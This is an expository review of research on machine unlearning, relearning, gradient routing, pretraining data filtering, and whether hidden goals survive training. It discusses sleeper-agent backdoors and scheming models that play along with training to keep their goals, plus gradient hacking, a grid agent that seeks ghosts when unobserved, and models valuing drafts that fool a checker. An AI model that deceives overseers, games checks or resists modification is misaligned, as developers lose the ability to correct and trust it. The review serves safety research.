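A model can recover unlearned material after retraining on data that contains none of it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B Llama 2 model until it could recite an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, and then unlearned the excerpt. After they retrained it on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the excerpt, it recited much more of the excerpt than it had after unlearning. They found a similar effect on a benchmark of hazardous biology questions. Gradient ascent cut the average rating of the model's answers to 1.27 out of 10, and retraining on harmless background text raised it to 6.2, close to the original level.

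In one test, the researchers deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from a set of passages, retrained the model on what remained, and tested whether it could recover the full name. It succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when the unlearning had gone further.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the unlearning loss, which lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it but doesn't break the association between one token and the next. To test this, they had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and did not contain "Mark". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if the original lists had repeated it seven times, in 23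 percent of tests if three times, and never if it had appeared once. Shallow refusals fail in a similar way, because a model that gets past the first token can still continue from there.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test which harmless text is most effective for relearning. It has three grades of retraining text, ranked by relevance to the unlearned material. For Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant was a description of the main character, followed by general material about wizards and magic, then the meaningless Latin that printers use as filler. They measured how much of the original model's answers reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the score was 0.29. Retraining raised it to 0.49 with the most relevant text and 0.35 with the general text, but left it at 0.29 with the filler. The order was the same in most of their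 other comparisons, so they concluded that relevance matters.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). The three texts differ in length, so a single pass through each gave the models different amounts of training. Recovery also rose and fell during retraining, so a score taken at the end could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on each text for the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, the relevant text lost most of its advantage. On the Harry Potter questions, even the Latin filler did about as well as the other texts.

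The form of the sentences used for retraining may matter more than their subject. In one experiment, a 7B Llama 2 model was made to unlearn what it knew about ten invented authors, then tested on whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded as in the test. After unlearning by 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors recovered none of the names, however long it ran, while retraining on the same wording restored names within a few steps.

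Gradient overlap accounts for the difference. In the unlearned model, the gradients for questions with the same wording pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradients for the forgotten questions, so a training step on one had nearly the same effect as a step on the other. The suppression had apparently become tied to the wording that all the forgotten questions shared, much as the German habit in *Homeopathic Learning* was first tied to the number task. Yoon and colleagues then reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This reduced the recovery, sped up the unlearning and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

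Their measure of form is crude, since it counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. By this count, Latin filler is about as similar to the Harry Potter questions as the relevant English text is. That fits the filler's surprising success, but a measure that cannot separate filler from English prose provides little evidence about grammar, so the experiment with authors' names is better evidence.

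### Neurons that mask an answer

If unlearning suppresses knowledge, there should be signs of the suppression inside the network. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for them by estimating how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer:

contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the answer. A positive contribution supports the answer, and a negative one works against it. Removing the knowledge should shrink the positive contributions. Yang and colleagues found that, after most unlearning methods, the positive contributions shrank less than the negative ones grew, so neurons still supported the answer while others now counteracted them.

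They then added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages negative contributions from growing, so that training lowers the positive ones instead. The table gives results for a 3B Llama model that had forgotten facts about celebrities. Its accuracy on these facts was zero immediately after unlearning. The columns show its accuracy, in percent, after two kinds of retraining, measured only on facts that the retraining left out.

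| Unlearning method | After retraining on a tenth of the forget set | After retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Gradient difference with the penalty | 14.8 | 13.3 |

Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so only accuracy well above that clearly indicates returning knowledge. By that standard, retraining on ordinary instructions restored little in this model. In a 3B Qwen model, however, it brought accuracy back to 63.6 percent after unlearning by gradient ascent, compared with 13 percent after unlearning with the penalty. Such a large difference from one added term supports the explanation. It does not show that the penalty removes everything, since the Qwen model with the penalty got 29.4 percent right after retraining on three-tenths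 of the forget set.

Working out what each neuron in a language model contributes takes a good deal of estimation. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks small enough to interpret directly. Each network learned to recognize several groups of inputs, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", with each group standing in for a fact. The first layer's weights show which neurons detect which group.

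Kodama and colleagues erased one group in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second strengthened the network's knowledge of the group, recorded how the weights changed, and applied the reverse of that change to the original network. The third trained a new network to imitate the original, using only data about the other groups. On a scale where 0 means that the weights still encode the group in the same pattern and 1 means that the pattern is unrelated, the distance from the original network was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent, less than 0.02 after the reversed change, and about 1 in the new network.

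They then retrained each network only on the remaining groups. The erased group came back within 60 epochs in 46 percent of the runs after gradient ascent, and in 83 percent after the reversed change. It never came back in the new networks. All the networks recovered the group when trained on it directly, but the new ones took longest.

The movement of the weights suggests how unrelated data can have this effect. Kodama and colleagues compared the change during retraining with the change that had erased the group. On average, between 91 and 100 percent of the retraining movement lay along the line of the erasing step, compared with about 42 percent expected for a random movement in a group of four inputs. Recovery therefore largely undid the erasure. The alignment may have another cause, however, because the four inputs in a group play identical roles, so any training is likely to move their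 weights together along the same line. Groups that the researchers had not erased showed nearly the same percentages, as this explanation predicts.

### Copying the answers into a new network

Lee and colleagues found that training a new network also solves the problem in language models. When they trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A developer who had the English-only model would not need to unlearn Korean, so the researchers then used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with standard methods and trained a new network to match its outputs. This is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller and cheaper models.

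The distilled models relearned Korean much more slowly than the models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The quality of the teacher affects how well distillation works, and distillation gave a weaker result after RMU than after a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU left the teacher with 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on the forgotten operations, while the other method left it with 80 percent and 1.3 percent.

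Distillation does not pass on suppressed knowledge because the new network learns only from the teacher's outputs. Suppressed knowledge does not affect those outputs, so no gradient builds it in the new network. The lack of a gradient that protects a dormant circuit from further training also keeps it out of the new network. Distillation on text without the trigger should therefore not transfer a backdoor either, though Lee and colleagues tested only knowledge and skills.

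Distillation amounts to training a model again, which is expensive. Their cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which replaces the weights entirely. More damage costs more computation to repair and makes relearning slower. At its strongest setting, on the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60 to 80 percent of the computation for that retraining, and labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. So a developer can correct a model late, but a thorough correction costs most of what it would cost to start again.

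### Confining a capability while the model learns it

Developers could avoid searching for the relevant weights by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by changing the backward pass. For each training example, a mask multiplies the gradients at chosen points in the network, so that examples about an unwanted subject mainly update a few designated units. The forward pass stays the same, and the whole network contributes to every answer. After training, the developer deletes the designated units and briefly trains the rest on ordinary data to repair the damage.

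In the toy network with 100 facts, this would put all the kᵢ weights in known positions, so the developer could delete them instead of relying on the gradient to reduce them.

The first test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The goal was to unlearn stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20 percent of the data. The model was then retrained on 64 of these stories to see how much it relearned. When every such story had a label, leaving them out of the training data gave the most lasting unlearning. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU after allowing for its effect on general performance. When only some of the stories had labels, gradient routing did better than leaving out the labeled ones.

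Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the designated units have learned something from the labeled stories, they also help predict the unlabeled ones. This reduces the error on those stories, so the rest of the network gets less gradient to learn the subject. The effect resembles gradient starvation, but here it helps the developer. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one internal channel, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that channel too.

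With this method, the more data they routed, the worse the model did on everything else. In a larger model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 common tokens related to virology, deleted the units, repaired the model and then retrained it on two virology texts. Its loss on other virology text was then 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary text was 0.03 higher. A rise of 0.18 makes each correct token about 17 percent less likely on average. The removal therefore had a modest effect that remained after retraining, though two texts are a light test of relearning.

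Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to an agent's behavior. The agent moved on a small grid and could end an episode at a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to seek only diamonds. They could check where it had gone in only some of the episodes, and the agent could tell which ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it avoided ghosts when they could check and went to nearby ghosts when they could not. With routing, the checked episodes trained one module to seek diamonds and another to seek ghosts, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. When they could check 5 percent of episodes, this did about as well as other methods with six times as much checking. The task was very simple, and the method works only if the remaining module behaves sensibly by itself.

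### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

The most direct way to shape a model early is to never show it the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological threats, then pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Both filters used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stricter one removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. In the other, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation for training.

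Models pretrained on data with one subject filtered out did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests and much worse on questions about that subject. Both results held through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, so filtering was more than ten times as durable. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on harmful text.

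These results have limits. The models were less capable than others of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice or short factual questions about a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Some questions were also easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option scored 46 percent on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions. They point out that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, though good training data might be expensive to obtain. Filtering also did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer.

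Filtering seems to work much less well for behavior than for facts. Other researchers found that models pretrained on data with toxic or harmful text removed were sometimes easier to attack after safety fine-tuning than unfiltered models. When O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one such model, the filtering did not consistently make it more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. They suggest that a filter can catch most of the documents that teach precise knowledge because these are a small share of the data, whereas a model can develop propensities, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, from almost any text. If that is right, deleting the relevant documents can keep a model from learning how to do a particular dangerous thing, but is not enough to keep it from becoming inclined to do harm.

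## Whether a model's goals can lie dormant

A goal is harder to define than a planted reply or a forgotten fact. Here it means whatever leads a model to take different actions in different circumstances to bring about the same kind of result. Precise goal shaping is the claim that gradient descent can set a model's goals as well as its behavior during training. Pope and Belrose's argument that training would dismantle a murder plot depends on some version of this claim. The backdoor experiments are evidence against it only if gradient descent can leave a goal intact, as it does a backdoor.

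### Goals at work during training

There is good reason to doubt that a model's goals can lie dormant. A backdoor is a response to a specific cue, so gradient descent doesn't correct it if the cue is missing from training. A goal that guides a model during training helps choose the answer on every example, so gradient descent can act on it. On this view, a model with a bad goal would misbehave a little in many situations, and training would correct the goal along with the misbehavior.

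The scratchpad models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* come closest to testing this, since they wrote out deceptive reasoning during safety training. Belrose and Pope's AI Optimists essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacks the main arguments that AIs will scheme, that is, behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later. In the discussion under it, Hubinger wrote that the sleeper agents disproved the idea that training removes deceptive reasoning because it is useless. A critic answered that the experiment had shown only that a model does not forget an explicitly trained backdoor when it trains on other behavior. Like Filan, the critic suspected that deceptive reasoning learned by imitation might respond to training differently from reasoning that serves an aim the model already has.

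Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the results the best evidence available. The critic gave more weight to evidence of how well instruction training generalizes. A commenter on a Redwood Research post similarly called the sleeper agents work normal backdoor research. The commenter preferred to ask which situations activate each of a model's values, and when rewarding a goal in one situation strengthens it in another, which is a question about gradient overlap.

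Hubinger's best point in the exchange is that the deceptive reasoning was active throughout. Safety training did not reduce it, and adversarial training made it more deceptive. The gradient could have reached the reasoning, but the reinforcement learning scored only the answers, which were good. Training can therefore correct a goal only if the goal is active and makes the scored output worse.

In a fuller defense on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger said the models probably began as instruction followers that had absorbed an instruction to deceive. They then reasoned about how to get through training and acted on that reasoning. He expects a model that became deceptive without help to reason similarly, but from a different motive. In the small models, though not in the largest, training roughly removed the reasoning step and left a model that did the right thing for its own sake, as some people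 had guessed it would.

Filan compared the models to an actor in an improvised scene, who behaves differently when the script changes but still doesn't share the character's motives. In one test, the researchers offered the models a reward for admitting their true goal. The model that had never had deceptive training accepted most often, apparently making up a goal to confess. The deceptively trained models accepted much less often and frequently reasoned that the offer was a trick. This suggests some loyalty to the planted goal, but the same models were inconsistent, invented the probabilities in their calculations and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong, so they are poor stand-ins for a model with a settled goal.

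### Two goals with the same loss

Hubinger also compared safety training to a high-stakes test of niceness. Some people would pass because they are nice and others because they know what a nice person would say, and a grader who sees only the answers cannot tell the two groups apart.

The same thing can happen in a network of two weights. Imagine a model that chooses between draft reports. Each draft has an accuracy a and a rating r from a checker, and the model values it at

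value = g₁ × a + g₂ × r

Training rewards the model for valuing each draft at its accuracy. The checker catches every error during training, so r = a in every example and the value is (g₁ + g₂) × a. A model with weights (1, 0) values only accuracy and one with weights (0, 1) values only the rating, but both value every training draft at its accuracy, so both have zero loss.

After release, the model's drafts go to a checker that is easier to fool. A sound draft has accuracy a = 4 and rating r = 4, and a flattering draft has a = 2 and r = 5. The accuracy model picks the sound draft because its a is higher, and the rating model picks the flattering draft because its r is higher.

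Suppose that training starts from some mixture of the two goals. If e is the error on an example and the loss is ½e², the gradients are

∂ℓ/∂g₁ = e × a

∂ℓ/∂g₂ = e × r = e × a

They are equal on every example, so every step moves both weights by the same amount. Training can change the sum g₁ + g₂ but not the difference g₁ − g₂, so the outcome depends on where the weights began.

| Weights (g₁, g₂) before training | After training | Value of the sound draft | Value of the flattering draft |
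|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| (0.1, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.8) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Both weights in this network affect the output on every example, and both receive the correct gradient for the error. But the difference between them gets no gradient, and that difference determines what the model does when ratings and accuracy differ. So a goal can be fully active in training and still have a part that gradient descent doesn't change. Adam wouldn't change the difference either, because identical gradients produce identical steps. Weight decay would pull it toward zero, but no faster than it shrinks the toy backdoor.

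Belrose and Pope are aware of this problem but think it is harmless. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the theory of natural selection by arguing that it could not make a frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots, since where the dots are nearly always flies, snapping at either feeds the frog equally well. Belrose and Pope reply that Fodor was wrong to assume there is a precise inner goal for selection to fix. In their view, talk of goals is a way to describe patterns of behavior. They argue that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet, and that such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

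This reply changes what the disagreement is about but doesn't settle it. The AI Optimists essay itself argues that a goal cannot change without a change in behavior in some possible situation. The accuracy model and the rating model do behave differently in situations that training left out, and one can describe that difference without mentioning inner goals. Similarly, a frog that chases dots does well in a pond but would starve in a room full of beads. Whether the difference between the models matters depends on how likely the situations left out of training are.

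In practice, two features rarely agree on every example. Checkers make mistakes in training too, and each mistake provides some gradient on the difference between the two features. The two-weight example is the limiting case, which real training approaches as such disagreements become rarer.

### Models that play along

Training on varied data may not change a strategic model's goal, because a capable AI with almost any goal has reason to give good answers so that its developers do not change it. Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis* critically examines the usual version of this idea, which requires the model's goals to survive the training it is trying to satisfy.

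The strict form holds that once a model starts playing along, its goals crystallize. They already lead it to seek the highest reward, so changing them would not raise reward, and gradient descent improves only the model's skills. Carlsmith doubts this because it assumes that goals and skills sit in separate parts of the model. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith expects the altruist to come out loving well-stacked bricks and perhaps caring less about the money's purpose, because the tastes and habits of attention that make someone good at a job are partly values.

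Belrose and Pope's essay supports him on the structure, arguing that training a whole network for its task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules, so a separate compartment for goals would be inefficient. If goals and skills share weights, the gradients that improve skills will also change the goals, which is the interference that sometimes disables backdoors. But this interference doesn't tend to make goals better. It follows whatever improves the score, so it can change a model's goals without making the model more honest.

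Carlsmith credits another difficulty to Katja Grace. A model that behaves well in training because it wants to escape and make paperclips would behave just as well if it wanted to make staples. The content of the goal then has no effect on the loss, so the goal seems free to "float around" among all those that would motivate the same good behavior. If the model foresees that it will end up wanting staples, playing along would not lead to more paperclips, so it may not play along. But the staple model that would replace it is in the same position, and if that model would not play along either, it would score worse and gradient descent would not move there. Carlsmith does not resolve this circularity, but he tentatively thinks that a model that expected its goal to be swapped in this way would not play along.

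A goal does not change merely because the training loss leaves it unconstrained. In the two-weight network, the gradient on g₁ − g₂ is zero on every example, so even the randomness of small batches does not change this difference. Something else has to alter the goal, such as weight decay or changes to shared weights.

A looser version of the hypothesis lets goals change a little. A model that wanted paperclips might still comply with training if it expected to end up wanting blue paperclips, since those are still paperclips. It might also prefer modest changes to the larger ones that open defiance would bring. How much change to expect depends on how much slack training leaves, meaning how far a model can fall short of the best score without being trained away. A scheming model uses some of its capacity to think about training and check whether the moment to defect has come. If this lowers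 its reward, the gradient pushes against it. This is Pope and Belrose's capacity argument applied to scheming that runs during training.

Carlsmith also considers a kind of gradient hacking in which a model deliberately ties its performance to its goal, so that any change to the goal would make it do worse. Its performance would have to respond even to tiny changes in the goal, because a gradient measures only the effects of tiny changes. Training might also remove the tie. He thinks this kind of gradient hacking would be hard for any model that is not wildly superhuman, which agrees with Millidge's argument.

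### What chooses among equally good goals

If two goals produce the same loss, something else determines which one the model ends up with. The counting argument, which Belrose and Pope quote from Carlsmith's work, is that a model needs a fairly specific goal to behave well for its own sake, whereas a huge range of long-term goals would lead it to behave well as a strategy. On this argument, training will probably find a scheming goal because there are more of them.

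Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with four-digit numbers could learn any of an astronomical number of functions that get those 992 right. Almost all of these functions get nearly everything else wrong. Trained networks still learn to add, so the number of functions that fit the data is a bad guide to what training finds. Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment with networks trained to fit their training data and fail elsewhere. These networks scored near 100 percent on the training set and below 53 percent on new examples, where guessing scores 50. They lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 percent on new examples. So networks with the same loss can behave very differently, but gradient descent is much more likely to reach some of them than others.

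Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, adds that a sound version of the counting argument would have to compare volumes of weight settings rather than numbers of functions, because some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. Nobody can yet estimate these volumes for scheming. He also says that rejecting the counting argument does not show that alignment is easy.

Carlsmith replied under the essay with an analogy. If all you know about Bob is that he ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. If you then learn that he played golf last week in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, that tells you he likes golf, but very little about what he eats. Similarly, evidence that gradient descent avoids overfitting tells us about one of its preferences. It would count against scheming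 only if it showed a preference for something that schemers lack. A schemer also behaves consistently in a sense, since it pursues the same goal in training and afterward.

That seems right to me as far as it goes, and it leaves the matter with evidence about what gradient descent does prefer.

Arguments about which goals training favors usually appeal to simplicity. The Redwood Research commenter suggested that a model that always plays along would end up with the simplest goal that reliably makes it do so, because a simpler goal frees capacity for the task. Belrose and Pope argue that simplicity instead counts against scheming. Networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it sees a subtle sign that it could now succeed. The backdoored models did learn such a switch, but only from training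 examples that required it.

Brown and Young's maze agents provide direct, small-scale evidence. An agent trained to reach a red cross could have learned to seek red things, crosses, or both, and would have earned the same reward in each case. Brown and Young then let each agent choose between pairs of 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that it had never seen. They scored each object by how strongly the agent preferred it. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the rest, although nothing in training required such consistency. Shape generally mattered more than color, and the cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, which matches known biases of image networks. Which of the equally rewarded goals an agent learned therefore followed a fairly regular pattern that the developers had not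 chosen.

Earlier training also affects the outcome, as the starting weights did in the two-weight example. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how a model's state at the start of reinforcement learning shapes the result, and one of its themes is that the rich get richer. Suppose, for example, that a model acts on goal A in 60 percent of its attempts, acts on goal B in 20 percent, and fails in the other 20 percent. Either goal earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The policy gradient changes each option's score by its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. By the time failures have dropped to 1 percent, the model acts on A in about 90 percent of its attempts and on B in about 9 percent, even though both goals earn the same reward. The same dynamic would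 strengthen a good inclination from pretraining as readily as a bad one.

### Drift

A goal that training does not hold in place might drift over many rounds of modification. Under what Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call the alignment drift hypothesis, an aligned model will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot, which random motion spreads out. They also raise the objection that hidden misalignment is a specific state too, so there would have to be some reason for drift to lead there more often than to alignment. The proposed reason is again the counting argument.

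One of their toy models follows 10,000 agents that differ in how easily they drift and how easily developers detect it. Developers remove the agents that drift quickly, leaving a population that drifts more and more slowly, so the aligned share falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When the starting population has fewer agents that hardly ever drift, misalignment builds up much faster.

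Their other toy model uses gradient descent, and its loss has the same structure as the two-weight example. A detector reports alignment plus a bias, capped at 1, and training rewards a high report. If we leave out the noise they add, and something occasionally lowers true alignment by 0.2, the report first drops from 1 to 0.8. The gradient is the same for alignment and the bias, so training raises each by 0.1, which returns the report to 1 but leaves true alignment at 0.9. After ten such drops and corrections, true alignment is zero and the detector still reports 1. Alignment also collapsed in their simulation, while the detector increasingly overstated it. A small penalty on the bias prevented the collapse. Such a penalty is realistic if fooling the detector would damage representations that the model needs for other work.

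Clymer and colleagues also fine-tuned two real language models and tested them on emails that set the law or honesty against the model's own survival, such as a request for advice on legislation for an AI off switch. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed little drift. In GPT-4o-mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis does not predict. They also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in honesty or harmlessness, mostly produced benign reasoning. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents but might hold for more capable ones.

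### Cave fish and idle weights

Natural selection cannot act on a trait that never affects survival or reproduction, just as gradient descent cannot act on a behavior that never affects the loss. But unused traits do not stay as they were. When a trait stops mattering, a condition biologists call relaxed selection, mutations that damage it are no longer a disadvantage, so they accumulate.

Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a much-studied fish, live in rivers and can see, while others live in dark caves and have lost their eyes. Neutral decay could explain much of this loss. If each of 100 genes for sight acquires a disabling mutation once in a million generations on average, a small population would lose about 16 of them in 175,000 generations without selection.

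Biologists have long disputed whether decay was the main cause of eye loss in cavefish. Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, compared the genomes of nearly 250 fish. They found signs of recent selection in 21 percent of the genome in cave populations and 14 percent in surface populations, and the selected genes included many involved in eye development. The selected variants dated from about the time the fish entered the caves, 160,000 to 190,000 generations ago, which suggests rapid adaptation. But a gene often affects several traits, so selection on an eye gene need not be selection against eyes. Borowsky (2013), in *Eye regression in blind Astyanax cavefish*, thinks that drift, direct selection against eyes and selection for other traits affected by the same genes probably all played a part. Rétaux and Casane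 (2013), in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, likewise conclude that drift and selection acted together.

Training has no counterpart to mutation, so an idle backdoor stays as it is unless weight decay or interference changes it. Evolution can also select against an unused part that is wasteful. For example, a mutation may happen to shrink a cave fish's eyes, and the fish may do better for it. Gradient descent doesn't try out random changes like this, so in this one respect it preserves hidden behavior better than evolution does, even though it is the more precise optimizer.

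In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes gives the example of a secret desire that lasts for years, but that desire may not be idle. He suspects that brains use a crude learning rule, temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward whenever the next prediction is higher or lower than the last one. If he is right, the example provides little evidence about language models.

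### Where the optimists' claim holds

Exact credit still works against a bad goal that makes the training answers worse, even slightly. Developers also choose the training data, which Pope and Belrose list among developers' advantages over parents. In the two-weight example, it is enough to add the flattering draft, with a = 2 and r = 5, to training with its correct value of 2. The model with weights (0.2, 0.8) values this draft at 4.4, so the error is 2.4, and the gradient is 4.8 on g₁ and 12 on g₂, the weight that caused the mistake. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both kinds of draft, so training ends there, at a speed that depends on how often the flattering drafts appear. The same thing happened when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few levels of CoinRun.

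Developers can use this freedom only if they think of the distinction and get the answer right. If the people labeling the flattering draft are fooled too, they will give it a value of 5, and training will push toward the weights (0, 1) just as precisely. Byrnes adds that controlling the data would help less with an AI that learned by thinking, the way a person can work out something new while staring at the ceiling.

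A strategic model is the hardest case. Whatever its goal, it would give the flattering draft a value of 2 in training, because it could predict which answer the developers were looking for. Extra examples can still shape its goal before it is able to reason this way, or when it cannot distinguish them from real use.
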